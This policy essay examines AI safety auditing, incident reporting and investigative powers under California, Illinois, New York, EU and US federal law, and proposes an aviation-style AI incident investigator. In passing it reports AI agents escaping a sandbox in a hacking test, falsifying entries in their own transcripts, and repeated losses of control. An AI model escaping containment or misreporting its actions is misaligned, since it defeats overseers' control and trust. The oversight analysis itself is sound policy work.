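California added two laws about auditors in September 2026. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls SB 813 a first-in-the-nation framework for independent assessments. A state agency must set criteria for approving "independent verification organizations" by January 2028. The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) does not require developers to hire one. The main incentive to do so is that a court can consider an audit as evidence if somebody sues over harm, although the audit doesn't decide the case.

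The other law, AB 1405, sets up a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), people will be able to report misconduct by registered auditors, and the state can investigate, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case for enforcement. If such a registry had covered the firms in the Delve affair, DeepDelver could have sent the draft reports to an official with power to act on them. But lawmakers weakened a rule on auditor independence. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit, while the enacted version bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit.

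The California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 premature because AI auditing lacks objective standards, Citizen Portal reports. A supporter compared AI audits with audited financial statements. The comparison partly supports the Chamber, because financial auditors can check a company's books against detailed accounting rules, and AI auditors have no rules as settled. Still, California has until 2029 to learn from the audits that Illinois requires.

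An earlier version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* required developers to hire a third-party auditor, but the legislature dropped that requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee and enforce the law (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The office can make rules, so New York could ask for fuller incident reports without passing another law. According to the law firm Akerman, neither New York nor California currently has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework.

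### The European Union

The European Commission has stronger powers than any of these states. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The strictest rules apply to models that pose "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations does. Developers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

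The Commission can demand documents and other information it needs to assess compliance. To check weight security, it could ask for a list of every copy of a model and who can decrypt each one, along with a year of access records. If the answers aren't enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for access to source code. A developer that refuses or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3 per cent is $600 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

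A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet these duties. Developers who follow it specify which attackers, including insiders, their security should withstand. The code also sets deadlines for reports, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights.

The Act leaves two gaps. Its articles on general-purpose models don't let officials enter a developer's premises, so the Commission has to rely on what the company hands over and what officials can learn from the model. The Act also excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran an unreleased research model, so OpenAI could argue that the tests of that model fell outside the Act.

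### Voluntary arrangements in Washington

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. NDTV Profit described the accord as legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding".

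Such a promise can still have some legal effect, because a regulator could accuse a company of deceiving its customers if it told them it was following the accord but had no auditor. A company that quietly chose a lenient auditor, however, would have kept its promise.

The federal government also tests some models before release, under an unpublished framework. An executive order of June 2026 asked developers to give the government access up to 30 days before release. The administration finished the framework by early August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that it was still confidential. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or reveal who took part. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model because Sam Altman mentioned it.

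De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that officials should keep some testing methods secret but wants them to publish what triggers a review, how long it can last and its possible outcomes. Export controls have long worked similarly, with public thresholds and classified assessments. De Mooy also notes that the order gives the government no power to compel developers to hand over models. Even a thorough test of a model's hacking skills would provide little evidence about whether its developer could contain it or protect its weights.

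### What counts as an incident

American incident reports are less informative than the deadlines suggest. In California and Illinois, a "critical safety incident" is one of four things:

- Someone accesses, alters or copies model weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
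- A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

Under these definitions, a developer might not have to report the theft of its best model until someone is hurt, which could be a year after the theft. The California Legislature used a wider definition in the same bill's whistleblower provisions, which also count a theft of weights that damages property.

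The Hugging Face attack might not qualify either. It injured nobody, and nothing suggests damage on the scale of $1 billion. The best argument for reporting it is that it fits the fourth definition, because agents falsified entries in some of their transcripts and the test was designed to measure hacking, not deception. OpenAI could reply that the falsifications were crude and didn't demonstrate a greater catastrophic risk. The public can't tell whether OpenAI filed a report, since California exempts these reports from its public records law.

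When an incident qualifies, the developer must give the date, the reason it qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, which could be just a sentence or two. California and Illinois officials must review the reports, but neither law gives them a specific power to demand the logs behind a report. PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* notes that New York's reports are also confidential.

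Employees may be a better source than the official reports. The California and Illinois laws both protect staff who work on safety incidents if they tell the attorney general about a violation or a serious danger. An on-call engineer who objected to continuing a dangerous test could reveal more than the developer's own statement, if the engineer was willing to take the risk.

### What investigators can compel

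Investigators have stronger powers under older laws that are not about AI, but these powers were designed for finding legal violations, and using them can take years to produce public evidence.

An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters on September 30, 2026, that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI laboratories. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The FTC can demand documents, written answers and testimony, and ask a court to enforce its demands. It usually investigates whether a company has treated consumers unfairly or deceived them. It could therefore compare OpenAI's statements about its safeguards with the company's internal records, but it might have less reason to establish exactly how agents escaped a sandbox. The FTC appears not to have published any findings yet.

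Congressional committees can subpoena records and witnesses. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the attack in September, according to Axios. Hearings can quickly put useful answers on the record, but members of Congress rarely have the time or technical staff to check those answers against millions of log entries. A letter from one senator is only a request, so a company can answer it selectively.

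Australian parliamentary committees can also summon witnesses and documents, but they would struggle to enforce a summons against people and records in California. They can more easily question Services Australia, which ran the Medicare portal and has its own logs of the intrusion.

California's attorney general can subpoena documents and testimony before suing, and can ask a judge to order a company to comply if it refuses. The state's dispute with OpenAI over redacted messages suggests that this process can be slow. Once the state has sued, it can request internal records and question employees under oath. The judge may keep much of this material confidential, and a settlement could end the case before the public sees any of it.

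American authorities receive short summaries of incidents, and the AI laws don't give them a routine way to check these reports. Consumer protection law lets them demand records when they suspect wrongdoing. But they might not be able to demand records of an incident that involves no obvious deception, even if other developers could learn a lot from it.

### An aviation-style investigator

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, has argued that if outsiders can get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, they can get access to AI developers as well. In aviation, the United States has a standing investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board. After an accident, it works roughly as follows:

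1. The airline reports the accident immediately and preserves the wreckage and records.
2. Investigators can enter the site, inspect related records and facilities, and issue subpoenas.
3. The airline and the manufacturer contribute technical knowledge, but the Board decides what to conclude.
4. The Board publishes a probable cause and recommends changes. It cannot fine anyone, and lawyers can't use its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

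An AI version would need a wider trigger than the one in California and Illinois, covering any unauthorised access to weights and any sandbox escape. With that trigger, investigators could have secured the repository's logs in May, interviewed the staff who let the June test continue, and examined the July 19 attack.

More than 80 losses of control have been reported at one developer, so the investigator would have to choose its cases. It might examine a few in depth and collect short technical reports on the rest. It would also need stronger legal powers and more protection from dismissal than the Cyber Safety Review Board, which could not compel evidence and whose members the government could dismiss in a day.

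Congress is considering several related proposals. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, includes independent audits. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about serious incidents reported to it. The Indian Express describes the AI Kill Switch Act as a bipartisan proposal for independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, who co-sponsors another bill, the FRONTIER Act, said he couldn't be sure that the Hugging Face attack was unprecedented, because reporting such incidents is still voluntary. None of these proposals appears to have become law by December 2026. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

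### Secrecy, cost and keeping fewer records

The most serious security objection is that an investigator's files would be worth stealing. An attacker could learn which weaknesses to try from a full report on how agents escaped, and a government office holding such reports on every developer would be an obvious target for foreign spies. Reading the material on site, as Illinois allows, reduces this risk, as does publishing technical details only after developers have fixed the weaknesses. But the risk doesn't justify withholding the cause of an incident indefinitely, because other developers may have the same flaw.

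Cost is a weaker objection. These figures are guesses, but 20 investigators at $400,000 a year each, including overheads, would cost $8 million a year. If ten developers shared the bill, each would pay $800,000. Illinois already makes large developers pay for administering its law. Finding 20 qualified people who don't depend on the developers for their next job would probably be harder than paying them.

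Developers might also record less if others could use the records against them. That could leave security incidents undiscovered, because recent discoveries depended on old transcripts. Anthropic found its April break-in at least 85 days later, and OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach. If both had deleted transcripts after 30 days, neither would have found these incidents by reviewing them. The Illinois and California laws require developers to keep certain unredacted documents, but they don't set a minimum period for keeping logs or agent transcripts.

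A legal duty to keep those records for, say, two years would deal with much of this problem. Developers also need transcripts to find faults in their own models, which gives them a reason to keep recording. It is harder to stop employees from becoming less candid. An engineer who expects a prosecutor to read the incident notes may write "reviewed, no action needed" and leave out the doubts that would have explained the decision. A rule like aviation's rule on lawsuits could partly address this by keeping an AI investigator's conclusions out of damages cases. The underlying logs would remain available to courts, so that a developer couldn't hide evidence merely by giving it to the investigator.
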